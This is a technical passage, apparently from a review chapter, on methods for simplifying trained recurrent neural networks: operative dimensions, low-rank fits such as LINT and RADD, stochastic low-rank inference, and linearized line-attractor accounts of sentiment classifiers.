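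The one-bit memory from the previous section illustrates the effect. With no input, it follows $d\kappa/dt = -\kappa + 2\tanh(\kappa)$, and from a starting value of 0.01, $\kappa$ rises to the stable state at 1.915. If a change in the weights subtracts a constant 0.02 from the velocity, the boundary between the two stable states moves from 0 to about 0.02. The starting value is now below the boundary, so $\kappa$ falls to about $-1.94$, reversing the stored bit. The same change would have little effect if the state were already close to 1.915.

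Output error is therefore a poor measure of how much a single direction matters. It can barely change while the flow changes considerably, then rise sharply because of a small change in a sensitive place.

### Operative dimensions

Krause and colleagues' alternative is to judge a direction by how much its removal changes the network's next step, at states that the network visits during the task. They call the directions that matter most by this measure operative dimensions. The procedure is as follows:

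1. Run the original network and average its path for each kind of trial. Pick states at regular intervals along these average paths; about 120 were enough for each of the two tasks.
2. At each state, find the unit vector $d$ whose removal changes the next step most. Removing it means replacing $J$ with $J - d\,d^{\top}J$, so that the recurrent connections can no longer push the state along $d$. Then look for further directions, each orthogonal to those already found.
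3. Multiply each direction by the size of the change it caused, pool the results from all the states, and use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the pool, $c_1, c_2, \dots$
4. Rebuild the weights from the first $k$ of these, as $J_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i c_i^{\top} J$, and run the network with its original input and readout weights.

For the standard network equation, the search in step 2 finds the direction of the recurrent input, $J\phi(x)$, because removing $d$ changes the velocity by an amount proportional to $|d^{\top}J\phi(x)|$, which is largest when $d$ points along $J\phi(x)$. Removing any direction orthogonal to $J\phi(x)$ does not change the velocity at that state, so each state contributes one direction. After the scaling in step 3, the pool consists of the recurrent inputs at all the sampled states. The operative dimensions are the principal components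 of this pool, calculated without subtracting the mean.

On average over 20 networks per task, 15 of these directions were enough for the decision task and 29 for the sine waves, by the same standard of four times the original cost. These are column dimensions, which limit where the recurrent input can push the state. Replacing $J$ with $J - J\,d\,d^{\top}$ instead limits what the recurrent weights read from the activity. This gives row dimensions, and the networks needed 27 of them for the decision task and 41 for the sine waves. Either set alone gives a complete reduced network, so the two counts don't need to be added.

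The reduced networks reproduced the original's internal trajectories as well as its outputs, and performance changed smoothly as directions were added back. The first few directions often made performance worse, because they mostly matter for states late in the trial and cannot sustain the dynamics needed at the start. On a harder task, in which a 200-unit network reads a handwritten digit one pixel at a time, the network needed 58 operative dimensions to keep 95% of its accuracy, whereas truncation by singular value required more than 175 components.

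The method depends on the choice of states. When Krause and colleagues sampled states at random from the whole state space, the resulting networks performed much worse at the same rank. This is probably because the method then reduces to truncation by singular value. If the firing rates at the random states have no preferred direction, the main directions of $J\phi(x)$ approach those of $J$ itself, which are the vectors $a_i$. The method's advantage over truncation comes entirely from using states that the network visits during the task.

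This also makes part of the result true by construction. The recurrent input at the sampled states cannot span more dimensions than the firing rates at those states, so a network with low-dimensional activity must have few operative column dimensions. Activity in these networks was low-dimensional even before training. A small number of operative dimensions is therefore little evidence that training found a simple mechanism, although it confirms that most of the weight matrix is unnecessary for the task.

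We also can't infer from the number of directions how many variables the dynamics need. Marraffa and colleagues reduced a 100-unit sine-wave network from Krause's group to two equations for each input level. The two-variable model settles into a loop. When the target frequency was 1.9 Hz, it oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz. This is compatible with the 29 directions, because a two-dimensional surface can curve through many dimensions of the state space, and a matrix that has to reproduce the flow along the surface needs directions for all of them. The 29 directions also have to serve every frequency at once.

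### Learned weights and the random weights beneath them

There is another obvious way to divide a trained matrix. Training starts from random weights $J_0$ and changes them by some amount $\Delta J$, so that

$$J = J_0 + \Delta J.$$

Since the untrained network could not do the task, it is tempting to treat $\Delta J$ as the mechanism and $J_0$ as background noise.

There is good evidence that training changes a network's weights in a way that is close to low-rank, even when nothing limits the rank. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained 256-unit networks on a two-channel memory task, a context-dependent decision task and a comparison of two pulses. They then truncated the weight changes $\Delta J$ by singular value and left the initial weights $J_0$ alone. Keeping between 2 and 10 rank-one components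 of $\Delta J$ brought the loss below 5% of its initial value. They found the same pattern in an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, trained to classify film reviews. Ten components of $\Delta J$ recovered its final accuracy, whereas truncating the whole weight matrices required more than half of their 256 components to do so.

But the low-rank change $\Delta J$ depends on the initial weights $J_0$ to work. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of $J_0$, which preserves their statistics but destroys any relation to $\Delta J$, performance fell sharply in all three tasks, except when the initial weights were very weak.

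They worked out the reason in a linear network that must turn a constant input into a target output. The random connections $J_0$ spread the input through the network and also carry activity towards the readout. Gradient descent fits $\Delta J$ to both effects, so that it responds to the pattern that the input produces through $J_0$ and produces the pattern that $J_0$ carries most effectively to the readout. To first order, each fit multiplies the effect of $\Delta J$ by $1/(1-g^2)$, where $g$ is the strength of the random weights. At $g = 0.6$, the two fits together amplify the effect about 2.4 times. Shuffling $J_0$ or deleting it altogether removes this amplification, and the calculation gives an output of about 41% of the target in either case.

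Keeping only the learned part of the weights, $\Delta J$, may delete an amplifier in the random initial weights, $J_0$, that the learned part relies on. If the reduced network then fails the task, $\Delta J$ could still carry the proposed mechanism, but at the wrong strength. Keeping $J_0$ and truncating only $\Delta J$ avoids this problem but leaves a full-rank weight matrix. That matrix is easy to store, because $J_0$ can be recreated from its random seed, but it is no easier to understand through a few latent equations. Projecting the whole matrix onto its operative dimensions avoids both problems, because it keeps whatever part of $J_0$ the activity uses.

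Learned changes are not always low-rank. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), truncating the changes in each of a model's trunk matrices to rank 50 preserved about 88% of their squared size but left performance at chance. Performance began to recover only at around rank 80 to 100. The components that mattered were spread among those with small singular values, as in the full weight matrices that Krause and colleagues truncated.

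### How close the reduced network stays to the original

The weights of a network cut down to its operative dimensions are a projection of the original's weights, without retraining. A network fitted from scratch, by contrast, can reproduce the original's activity with unrelated weights. If the projection keeps enough directions, the reduced weights $J_k$ and the original weights $J$ satisfy $J_k\phi(x) = J\phi(x)$ at every sampled state, so the recurrent input at those states is unchanged. This makes the reduced network much less likely to perform the task by a different mechanism.

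There is no such guarantee at other states, because the reduced network lacks the part of $J\phi(x)$ that lies outside the chosen directions, and that part could be large. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that the method guarantees the dynamics only at the states they sampled, and that an average path may cross regions that no single trial enters. They included noise when measuring output cost, which tests states slightly off the path. They also found that the first few directions preserved the slowest mode near the original network's slow points, but recovering the fast-decaying modes required the full matrix. Those modes return the state to a line attractor, so a reduced network could integrate evidence correctly and still respond differently when pushed off the line.

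In the decision network, directions that Krause and colleagues took from states in one context worked poorly in the other, but directions from trials ending in one choice worked fairly well for trials ending in the other. A reduction can therefore be adequate for every state in the sample and still fail in another context. The results fit the separate line attractors that Mante and colleagues found for the two contexts.

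The same problem arises with new inputs. In the location-tracking networks, the smaller components of the weights correct errors in the location estimate. When the researchers changed the agent's speed for a single step, the full network's estimate became inaccurate but recovered on the next step. The estimate did not recover in a network cut to its two largest components just before that step. A test confined to typical speeds would require much less correction, so the weights that provide it could look unnecessary.

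In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) looked for a class of weights that networks in general can do without, but found no group that was safe to delete in all of the few small networks he tested. He rewrote the recurrent matrix as a set of modes with one-way couplings between them, then deleted groups of couplings. In one network that had learned to replay a sequence, deleting the couplings among the weaker modes left accuracy at 100%, while deleting those from weaker to stronger modes cut it to about 64%. In networks trained on the context-dependent task, deleting the couplings among the weaker modes raised error from about 1% of the target's variance to about 95%. Dräger also points out that a deletion may be harmless just because it misses the directions that the activity occupies, which is the property that Krause and colleagues' method looks for directly.

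A network that still performs well after a deletion may also have been using the deleted part. Rangamani's network represents numbers using six frequencies, and removing any one of them left its accuracy above 99%, because the others could compensate for the loss. Removing four cut accuracy to 28%, and removing all six left it at chance.

A change in the weights can also leave the outputs unchanged while altering how the network produces them. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) took a 64-unit network trained on the three-bit memory task and moved its weights in directions that barely affect the loss. These walks were not steered towards any particular result, but they produced dynamics as different from the starting network's as those of independently trained networks are. This is a good reason to judge a direction by its effect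 on the next state, as Krause and colleagues do, and not by the loss alone. Even weights with no effect on present behaviour may matter later. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes networks that function identically until further learning exposes differences in their connectivity.

Operative dimensions also leave most of the mechanism unexplained. A rank-15 network has 15 latent variables, and showing that it can do the task does not show that it uses a line attractor. Testing that would require finding the reduced network's own fixed points and checking that they account for its performance. Fifteen is roughly the number of directions these particular networks need to keep following their own trajectories. The task itself requires fewer, since networks trained at rank one can do it. Selecting among the trained weights, whether by operative dimensions or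 by the rank-one pieces that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses for language models, keeps the reduced model tied to the original's solution. Reducing the model to one or two latent variables usually requires replacing the trained weights with newly fitted ones, as LINT does.

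## Training a small network to imitate the original

Machine-learning engineers often train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. They usually want a model that needs less computation, so they train it to reproduce the large model's outputs, typically the probability of each possible answer, and care little about how it arrives at them. Someone testing an explanation cares a great deal about how, and can train the small model on the original's internal states instead. In a direct comparison between the two targets, only the network trained on states succeeded, even though matching the states as well as the answers sounds harder to learn.

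### Three ways to train two units

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2020) made the comparison in *Reverse-engineering recurrent neural network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice*. On each trial, a stimulus appears on the left or the right, and the mouse has to report the side. Some stimuli are very faint. For a block of 20 to 100 trials, 80% of the stimuli appear on one side, and then the favoured side switches without warning. A good performer therefore keeps an estimate of the current stimulus, which changes within a trial, and an estimate of the favoured side, which should last for many trials.

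The original network had 50 units. At every time step it received noisy evidence for the left and for the right, along with a feedback signal about reward. According to the preprint by Schaeffer and colleagues, two principal components accounted for about 89% of the variance in its activity. The plane they define contained most of the network's readout for the stimulus side, as well as a direction from which a classifier could identify the favoured side about 83% of the time.

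Their method, Representation and Dynamics Distillation (RADD), trains a small network to follow the original's activity along chosen directions. Let $h_t$ be the original's state at step $t$, and let $P$ be a matrix that projects it onto those directions. The small network starts at $\hat z_1 = P h_1$ and then updates itself:

$$\hat z_t = \tanh(A\,\hat z_{t-1} + B\,o_t),$$

where $o_t$ contains the three inputs. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ to minimize

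$$\sum_t \left| P h_t - \hat z_t \right|^2 .$$

The small network computes each new state from its own previous state, not the original's. Its errors can therefore build up from step to step during training, and the loss penalizes them. Smith and colleagues restarted the linearized models at every step, so errors could not build up in this way.

On their conference poster, Schaeffer and colleagues compare three two-unit networks, the first trained on the original's states with RADD, the second on the original's outputs, and the third on the task itself. Only the first reproduced the original's flow fields and its psychometric curves, which show how its choices varied with stimulus strength. In the preprint, the network trained on the task failed to recognize blocks even after four times as many training steps.

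Fiete Lab's summary, *Long overdue* (2021), describes a small network solving a problem that a small network trained directly on it "cannot". But all three networks have two units, so two units are enough, and direct training failed to find the right weights. Failure to train a small network on a task is therefore poor evidence that the mechanism needs more units. The same applies to rank. Dubreuil and colleagues trained networks at each rank and took the smallest rank that worked. This showed that that rank is enough, but a lower rank might still work with weights that training did not find.

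The difference probably arises because the outputs contain little information about the block. When the stimulus is strong, the right answer is obvious whichever side the block favours, so a poor block estimate adds almost nothing to the output loss. The estimate matters mainly when the stimulus is faint, but a loss on internal states includes a separate error term for it at every step.

It is unclear how often this happens. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2020), one reviewer objected that the submitted draft had no statistics and seemed to describe a single trained network. The researchers replied that they had checked four networks, but they did not plan a statistical comparison. The original was also a trained network with no known mechanism to recover, so they could check the copy only against the original's behaviour and flow field.

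### What the two equations show

The preprint gives the weights of the two-unit network. Writing $s$ for the stimulus estimate and $b$ for the block estimate, with positive values meaning "right", the equations are

$$s_t = \tanh(0.54\,s_{t-1} + 0.31\,b_{t-1} - 0.19\,o^L_t + 0.20\,o^R_t + 0.005\,r_t),$$

$$b_t = \tanh(0.19\,s_{t-1} + 0.84\,b_{t-1} - 0.04\,o^L_t + 0.04\,o^R_t + 0.021\,r_t).$$

Evidence moves the stimulus estimate about five times as far as it does the block estimate. The reward signal $r$ has very little effect on either. The two estimates reinforce each other through the weights 0.31 and 0.19.

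Suppose the stimulus and block estimates both start at zero and one observation favours the right by one unit. The stimulus estimate rises to 0.20 and the block estimate to 0.04. Three steps later, with no further input, the stimulus estimate has fallen to about 0.07, while the block estimate has doubled to about 0.08. Much of the evidence about the block therefore arrives through the stimulus estimate. After that, both estimates shrink by about 2.5% per step. The remaining stimulus estimate biases the next choice towards the favoured side, which is how information about the block affects the network's choices.

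The eigenvalues of the recurrent weights are about 0.975 and 0.40, giving time constants of roughly 40 steps and 1.1 steps. If we delete the two weights that connect the estimates, the block estimate decays with a time constant of about 6 steps. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the original network's shortfall from ideal Bayesian performance to this coupling. In the two-unit copy, the coupling also provides most of the memory, so without it the block estimate would need another way to persist.

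Both eigenvalues in the equations are below one, so without input the copy's memory decays to a single fixed point at zero. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a line attractor in the original network, but its counterpart in the copy is a slow path towards zero, much as Marraffa and colleagues argued for a different network. Steady input moves the fixed point. With strong evidence for the right, at 2.5 units per step, the estimates settle at about 0.82 for the stimulus and 0.68 for the block. Equally strong evidence for the left gives roughly the same values with the signs reversed.

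These calculations use the preprint's rounded weights, and the final network was probably slightly different. The slides for a conference talk on the work (Schaeffer, 2020) give time constants of 1.33 and 56.65, without units. Rounding could explain the gap between 40 and 56.65, but not the one between 1.1 and 1.33.

According to the preprint, the two-unit network was correct on 86.87% of trials and the original on 85.50%. This small advantage isn't evidence of a better mechanism, because the researchers could choose the length of the two-unit network's readout vector, and that length affects accuracy. A network answers once the probability of one option passes 0.9. A longer readout reaches that threshold on weaker evidence, which makes answers faster but less accurate.

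The two units are also easy to interpret partly because the researchers chose directions for $P$ that make the first unit represent the stimulus and the second the block. They got similar results with the first two principal components, so the copy's success did not depend on this choice, but its units would then have been harder to label.

### LINT keeps the units and limits the rank

Valente and colleagues designed LINT, short for Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories, to find the important directions as part of the fit. Instead of cutting the number of units, they give the copy one unit for each unit in the original and restrict the rank of its recurrent weights. Training minimizes

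$$L = \sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \left[ \phi\big(x_i^{(c)}(t)\big) - \phi\big(\hat x_i^{(c)}(t)\big) \right]^2,$$

where $x$ is the original's activity and $\hat x$ is the copy's. The sums run over trials or task conditions $c$, units $i$ and times $t$. Gradient descent adjusts the connectivity vectors $m$ and $n$ and also the input vectors $I$, so the copy does not have to receive its inputs in the same way as the original.

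The researcher chooses the rank. Valente and colleagues fit networks of increasing rank and look for the point beyond which more rank barely improves the fit. They measure fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a fit no better than predicting the average. Deciding what counts as "barely" takes judgement, as does setting the tolerance for slow points, but in their main examples $R^2$ levelled off early enough to make the choice easy.

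Since the units correspond one to one, the original's readout vector $w$ can be attached to the copy unchanged. The difference between the two outputs is then

$$z - \hat z = w^{\top}\left[\phi(x) - \phi(\hat x)\right].$$

Checking the copy's outputs is useful because its activity doesn't perfectly match the original's, and only a perfect match would guarantee the same outputs. A copy with an $R^2$ of 0.91 misses 9% of the variance, and the readout could depend on exactly that part. Correct answers from the copy rule this out.

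The correspondence also lets researchers silence the same units in both networks. Valente and colleagues did this, but what their experiment proves is disputed.

### Recovering weights from activity

To check LINT against a known answer, Valente and colleagues first trained low-rank networks of 512 units on four tasks. They then fitted new networks of the same rank and size to the activity of the originals. All four copies performed their tasks accurately with the original readout. The table gives the fit to the activity and the correlation between the original and recovered weights.

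| Task | Rank | Correlation of effective connectivity | Correlation of all weights | Fit to activity ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Context-dependent decisions | 1 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Working memory | 2 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 2 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

The weights correlate only moderately, at 0.39 to 0.57. The effective connectivity matches much better on three of the tasks because it leaves out the part of the weights that has little effect on activity.

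To see which part that is, recall that a low-rank network without noise stays within the space spanned by its $m$ vectors and input vectors. We can split each $n$ vector into a part inside that space, $n_{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to it, $n_{\perp}$. The second part is like the vector $q$ in the one-bit memory: in a large network with irregular weights, its contributions to the recurrent input mostly cancel. Dropping it leaves the effective connectivity:

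$$J^{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_r m^{(r)}\, n_{\parallel}^{(r)\top}.$$

Gradient descent helps explain why the irrelevant parts differ so much. The recurrent input depends on $n$ only through $n^{\top}\phi(\hat x)$, so the gradient with respect to $n$ is always a combination of firing-rate patterns that occurred in training. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the component of $n$ orthogonal to those patterns. The original and the copy start from different random values, so these components still differ after training.

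Of the four copies, the one for delayed match-to-sample fit the activity best but recovered the effective connectivity worst. The context-dependent copy had the worst fit, yet it tied for the best recovery. An excellent fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the fitted weights are right, even when the copy has the correct rank and the same number of units as the original.

Two explanations are plausible, but neither fits all four tasks. The first is that a task explores only some combinations of a network's latent variables, so copies that differ elsewhere can fit equally well. This is a bigger danger with two latent variables than with one, but the working-memory network also had two and scored 0.93. The second is that the cancellation of $n_{\perp}$ may fail when the units form several populations. In that case, the overlap of $n$ with the other vectors matters within each population, and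 a single projection across all the units can lose some of that overlap. Dubreuil and colleagues found that match-to-sample needed two populations, but they found the same for the context-dependent task, for which the correlation was 0.99.

### Copying networks with unrestricted weights

In these tests, the original was a low-rank network, so a perfect low-rank copy was possible. Most trained networks are full-rank, so a low-rank copy can only approximate them. Valente and colleagues fitted low-rank copies to full-rank networks that performed the context-dependent decision task or delayed match-to-sample with 100% accuracy.

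A rank-one copy was enough for the context-dependent task. It closely reproduced the original's activity and made the right choices with the original readout, and higher ranks improved the fit only slightly. Truncating the original's weights by singular value required rank four or five for a comparable fit, and a much higher rank when the researchers changed the training settings. This dependence on settings may be why Krause and colleagues had to keep 88 of 100 components in their networks. For delayed match-to-sample, rank two was enough, again far below what truncation required. The results were similar across many networks with different random seeds and settings.

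LINT needed only one fitted direction, whereas Krause and colleagues needed 15 operative dimensions for a similar task. They trained different networks and used a different standard of accuracy, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But LINT also has more freedom. Operative dimensions preserve the original's recurrent input, including the way the recurrent weights spread external inputs through the network. LINT can build some of that spreading into its fitted input vectors, which don't count towards the rank. On the context-dependent task, a rank-one copy has four input vectors, two for the evidence and two for the context, so its activity can occupy five dimensions.

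The drawback of this freedom is that a copy can send an input straight to a place that the original reaches through several recurrent steps, and if the activity ends up looking the same, the loss barely changes. On the other hand, Valente and colleagues did not specify what LINT's latent variable should represent, yet in the fitted copy, activity along $m$ represented the accumulated evidence and the choice. With RADD, the researchers had decided in advance what each unit would represent.

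Tasks that need only one or two latent variables are an easy test for a low-rank method. Valente and colleagues therefore tried a harder one, K-back, in which a network receives a sequence of pulses, each $+1$ or $-1$, and must report the $K$-th most recent. The network has to remember at least $K$ bits, so they expected it to need a rank of at least $K$. The rank that LINT identified rose linearly with $K$.

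That expectation is reasonable, but it isn't a strict lower bound. A single latent variable could move two-thirds of the way towards $+1$ or $-1$ with each pulse and stay still in between. Its value would record the whole sequence, because each pulse would contribute a third as much as the one after it. A rank-one network with enough populations could approximate this and decode the answer. This solution would be very fragile, because the tenth most recent pulse would contribute almost 20,000 times less than the latest one, and even slight noise would swamp it. The linear growth therefore shows how many variables the trained networks used, which may be more than the task requires.

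Valente and colleagues also tested copies fitted to only some of the original's units, as in a brain recording. With every unit observed, a copy with unrestricted rank fitted the activity of a context-dependent network slightly better than a rank-one copy. As they reduced the number of observed units, the rank-one copy's performance declined less, and it still performed well with only 1% of the units. This makes sense if one shared variable drives most of the activity, because a few units are then enough to reveal it. An unrestricted copy has many more weights to fit and can explain the same activity through connections that the original doesn't have. However, a good fit is only limited evidence for a mechanism, because the wrong mechanism can also fit well when some units are unobserved.

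They then applied LINT to Mante and colleagues' recordings from two monkeys, with 727 neurons from one and 574 from the other. Before fitting, they averaged the activity over trials, kept only its 12 strongest components and subtracted each neuron's mean response across conditions. Rank-one networks fitted to the processed activity achieved an $R^2$ of 0.66 and 0.57 on conditions left out of the fit, and higher ranks improved these values only slightly.

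Brain recordings come with no readout to reuse, so Valente and colleagues had to add one before the fitted networks could do the task. Success is therefore less impressive than it was for the artificial networks. It shows only that the copy's activity contains enough information to choose correctly, and the monkey's brain may use that activity differently. They also assumed that the choice signal arises within the recorded area. If it came from elsewhere in the brain, a network that receives only the evidence and the context would still have to generate it internally. Because the monkeys' actual mechanism is unknown, these fits are hypotheses about the monkeys rather than tests of LINT.

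### Noise, and a complete list of fixed points

Squared error can mislead when the original network is noisy. For example, if a network oscillates steadily but noise makes its timing drift, two runs of it soon fall out of step. Once their timing is unrelated, the average squared difference between them is twice the difference between one run and a flat line at its average. A loss that compares runs point by point would therefore be lower for a copy that does not oscillate than for a perfect copy of the mechanism.

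Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* by including the noise in the model. Their low-rank network has random fluctuations in its latent variables, and they fit it by making the recorded activity as probable as possible. The method tracks a set of candidate paths, which statisticians call particles. At each step it does the following:

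1. It copies the candidates that have explained the data well so far and discards those that have not.
2. It moves each candidate forward, using the network's prediction and, in most versions, the next observation as well. The noisier the dynamics are relative to the recording, the more the observation counts.
3. It reweights each candidate by how probable the new observation and the move itself are under the model.

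The weights give an estimate of how probable the whole recording is, and gradient descent adjusts the network to raise this estimate. Because the data keep correcting the candidates during fitting, a high estimate does not by itself show that the network can run alone. Pals and colleagues also ran the fitted network without any data and compared the statistics of the activity it generated with those of the original.

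The researchers tested whether their fitting method could recover known networks. They trained a rank-two network to oscillate, added noise to its latent variables and to the recorded activity, and fitted a second network to the result. The second network recovered both the oscillation and the amount of noise. It also recovered the oscillation from simulated spike counts, up to a shift and a change of scale. In another test, the original network remembered an angle using an approximate ring of stable states, and the fitted network reproduced the ring. The estimated amount of noise was wrong when the researchers used too few candidate latent states or moved them forward without using the next observation.

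These are good tests of the fitting procedure, but they are favourable because the known network was itself low-rank, as in the LINT validation, so the fitted network could represent its mechanism. They do not show what happens when the original uses a mechanism that a network of the chosen rank cannot represent.

Sussillo and Barak's search for fixed points can miss some, but Pals and colleagues can find them all for a low-rank network with piecewise-linear units. The simplest such unit outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Once we know which units are above their thresholds, we can treat the network as linear and find any fixed point by solving a few linear equations.

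A network of $N$ such units has $2^N$ combinations of units above and below threshold, which is hopeless to check when $N$ is 1,000. In a rank-$R$ network without input, however, the state moves in only $R$ dimensions, and each unit's threshold divides that space with a flat boundary: a point on a line, a line in a plane, and so on. $N$ boundaries can create at most

$$\sum_{r=0}^{R} \binom{N}{r}$$

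regions. For 1,000 units this is 1,001 regions at rank one and 500,501 at rank two. In each region, the method solves $R$ linear equations and keeps the solution if it lies inside the region. The cost still climbs steeply with rank, to about 167 million regions at rank three, so the guarantee is most practical for the very low ranks that make a reduced model easy to understand.

The list is complete only for the fitted network. If the fit is wrong in some part of the state space, the method will find fixed points that the original does not have. It also misses slow points, where the drift is small but not zero. On an approximate ring, it returns only the few states where the drift is exactly zero, so a researcher still has to look at the flow between them to see that the network can store an angle there.

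## Replacing the network by linear or piecewise-linear dynamics and a readout

A low-rank copy has few latent variables, but it is still nonlinear, so the effect of one input can depend on every input before it. A linear system is easier to understand because its response to a sequence is the sum of its responses to each input alone. If a trained network is nearly linear around its fixed points, researchers can replace it with linear dynamics and a readout, then calculate what each input contributes to the output. Sentiment classification suits this approach well because its inputs are words, and anyone can check whether a word's contribution makes sense.

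### From a trained network to a word count

A network that reads a review updates its state with every word, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the vector that represents word $t$. After the last word, $T$, the readout computes $z = w^{\top}h_T + b$, and a positive $z$ means a positive review. Linearizing around a fixed point $h^*$ gives

$$\Delta h_t = J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t,$$

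where $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$. The matrix $J^{\text{rec}}$ is the Jacobian with respect to the state, and $J^{\text{inp}}$ is its counterpart for the input, which determines how far each word moves the state. If the network starts at the fixed point, applying this equation $T$ times gives

$$\Delta h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(J^{\text{rec}}\right)^{T-t} J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t .$$

Each word now has a term of its own. We can split $J^{\text{rec}}$ into modes, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_a$, a right eigenvector $r_a$ and a left eigenvector $\ell_a$, and then apply the readout:

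$$z = z^* + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a} \left(w^{\top} r_a\right)\,\lambda_a^{\,T-t}\,\left(\ell_a^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x_t\right).$$

Here $z^*$ is the output at the fixed point. The last factor is the amount of the word that enters mode $a$, the middle factor is the fraction of that amount that remains at the end of the review, and the first factor is the mode's effect on the output.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues concentrated on the slowest mode, whose time constant was about 1,000 words. The first word of an average review, 175 words long, still has about 84% of its effect on this mode at the end. In the next two modes, with time constants of about 100 words, only 17% would remain. Setting $\lambda_1$ to one and dropping the other modes leaves

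$$z \approx z^* + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta(x_t), \qquad \beta(x) = \left(w^{\top} r_1\right)\left(\ell_1^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x\right).$$

This is a bag-of-words model, one of the oldest methods of text classification. It adds up a fixed weight for each word and ignores word order. The left eigenvector $\ell_1$ is the selection vector.

The network's weights were consistent with this formula. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a separate bag-of-words classifier to pick strongly positive, strongly negative and neutral words, then calculated $\ell_1^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x$ for each word at each of the roughly 500 approximate fixed points. Positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. The right eigenvector $r_1$ pointed along the line of fixed points, so the part of each word's input that the network kept moved the state along the line. When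 started from states it had visited and given no input, the network came almost to rest within a few steps, which suggests that it spends most of a review close to the line.

### One step at a time, or left to run

These findings make the linear model plausible, but they do not show that it can replace the network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues first tested it one step at a time. At every word, they took the network's true state, linearized the network around the nearest fixed point, and predicted the next state. The typical error was about 10% of the length of the state vector. Most words barely move the state, so predicting no movement might also give a small error. Comparing the error with the size of the movement would be a harder test.

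They then ran the linear dynamics for many steps without resetting the state to the network's. Errors accumulated, the trajectory diverged from the network's, and the linearized model classified reviews much less accurately than the network did.

A line attractor makes this problem worse because the mode that preserves evidence also preserves errors. If every step adds a small error $\varepsilon$ along the line and the time constant is 1,000 words, then over 175 words errors in the same direction add up to about $160\varepsilon$, and independent random errors to about $12\varepsilon$. The one-step test does not detect this accumulation because it discards the error after each word.

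A linear model trained directly on the reviews did far better, with accuracy only about 3% below the network's. Linear dynamics are therefore powerful enough for most of the task, and the linearized network probably fails because its approximations are slightly wrong. This complicates the sufficiency argument, because the linear model that performs well was not derived from the network.

The task is also easy for any model that counts words. On Yelp reviews, a bag-of-words classifier scored 93.37% and the main network, an LSTM, scored 95.05%. On IMDB film reviews, the classifier scored 88.53%, higher than all four types of recurrent network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained. A line attractor that adds up word weights can account for most of this performance, but not for the LSTM's lead of 1.68 percentage points on Yelp.

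### How "not" changes the words after it

Shuffling the words in a review doesn't change a bag-of-words model's answer. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the input to their best network, a gated network called a GRU, trained on Yelp reviews. This lowered its accuracy by about 4%, to roughly that of a bag-of-words model. The other gated networks lost a similar amount. A network without gates lost almost nothing, and its response to "awesome" hardly changed after "not", so a bag-of-words model may explain nearly all of that network's behavior.

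The linear model cannot handle "not bad" because each word contributes independently of the others. To reverse "bad", "not" has to change the network's sensitivity to "bad", so $J^{\text{inp}}$ must take a different value after "not" than at the fixed point.

To see how a network does this, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo invented a small language. Five words had values from −2 to +2, one word doubled the value of the next word, and another reversed the values of the next four. They trained a network to output the running total. Words with a value moved the state along a line attractor, as before, but the two modifiers pushed it off the line, into regions where the network responded differently to the next word. The displacement lasted one step for the doubling word and four for the reversing word, matching the language's rules. Removing one fast-decaying mode from the displaced state eliminated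 the doubling, and removing one pair of oscillating modes eliminated the reversal.

Nobody had labelled the modifiers in the Yelp reviews, so the researchers looked for words that changed $J^{\text{inp}}$. They started the trained GRU on the line attractor, gave it each of the 10,000 most common words in turn and measured how much $J^{\text{inp}}$ had changed afterwards. Most words changed it very little. The exceptions included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious modifiers such as "zero" and "two", which make sense in reviews that mention "zero stars" or "two stars".

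Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in how the modifiers displaced the state. The state returned to the line with average time constants of 2.6 words along one direction and 4.3 along the other. Neither direction appeared in the top two principal components of the network's overall activity, so a reduced model fitted to those components could match the network's trajectories very closely but be unable to process "not".

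Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested the directions by removing them from the network's state after every word. The network still added up positive and negative words but no longer adjusted them for context. This intervention is stronger evidence about the network than any agreement in accuracy between it and a simpler model.

They also found that the network gives extra weight to the beginning and end of a review. Its initial state is off the line, in a position much like the one that "extremely" produces, so it amplifies the opening words. Removing this displacement lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, while removing two random directions had no effect. Closing words count for more because a word's effect on the output starts large and takes about 50 words to settle. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of each review gave these effects time to settle and led to another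 20 errors on the test set. Twenty is a small number, but the same change also led to about 1,000 more errors on the much larger training set.

### A word count with modifiers

The researchers next looked for a simple description of how $J^{\text{inp}}$ changes off the line. They approximated it by

$$J^{\text{inp}}(h) \approx J^{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \left[d_p^{\top}(h - h^*)\right] A_p .$$

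Each $d_p$ is a direction in the state space, and each $A_p$ is a fixed matrix. The further a modifier pushes the state along $d_p$, the more of $A_p$ the network adds to its normal sensitivity. One such term captured 83% of the variation in $J^{\text{inp}}$ across modifiers, two captured 96% and three captured 98%.

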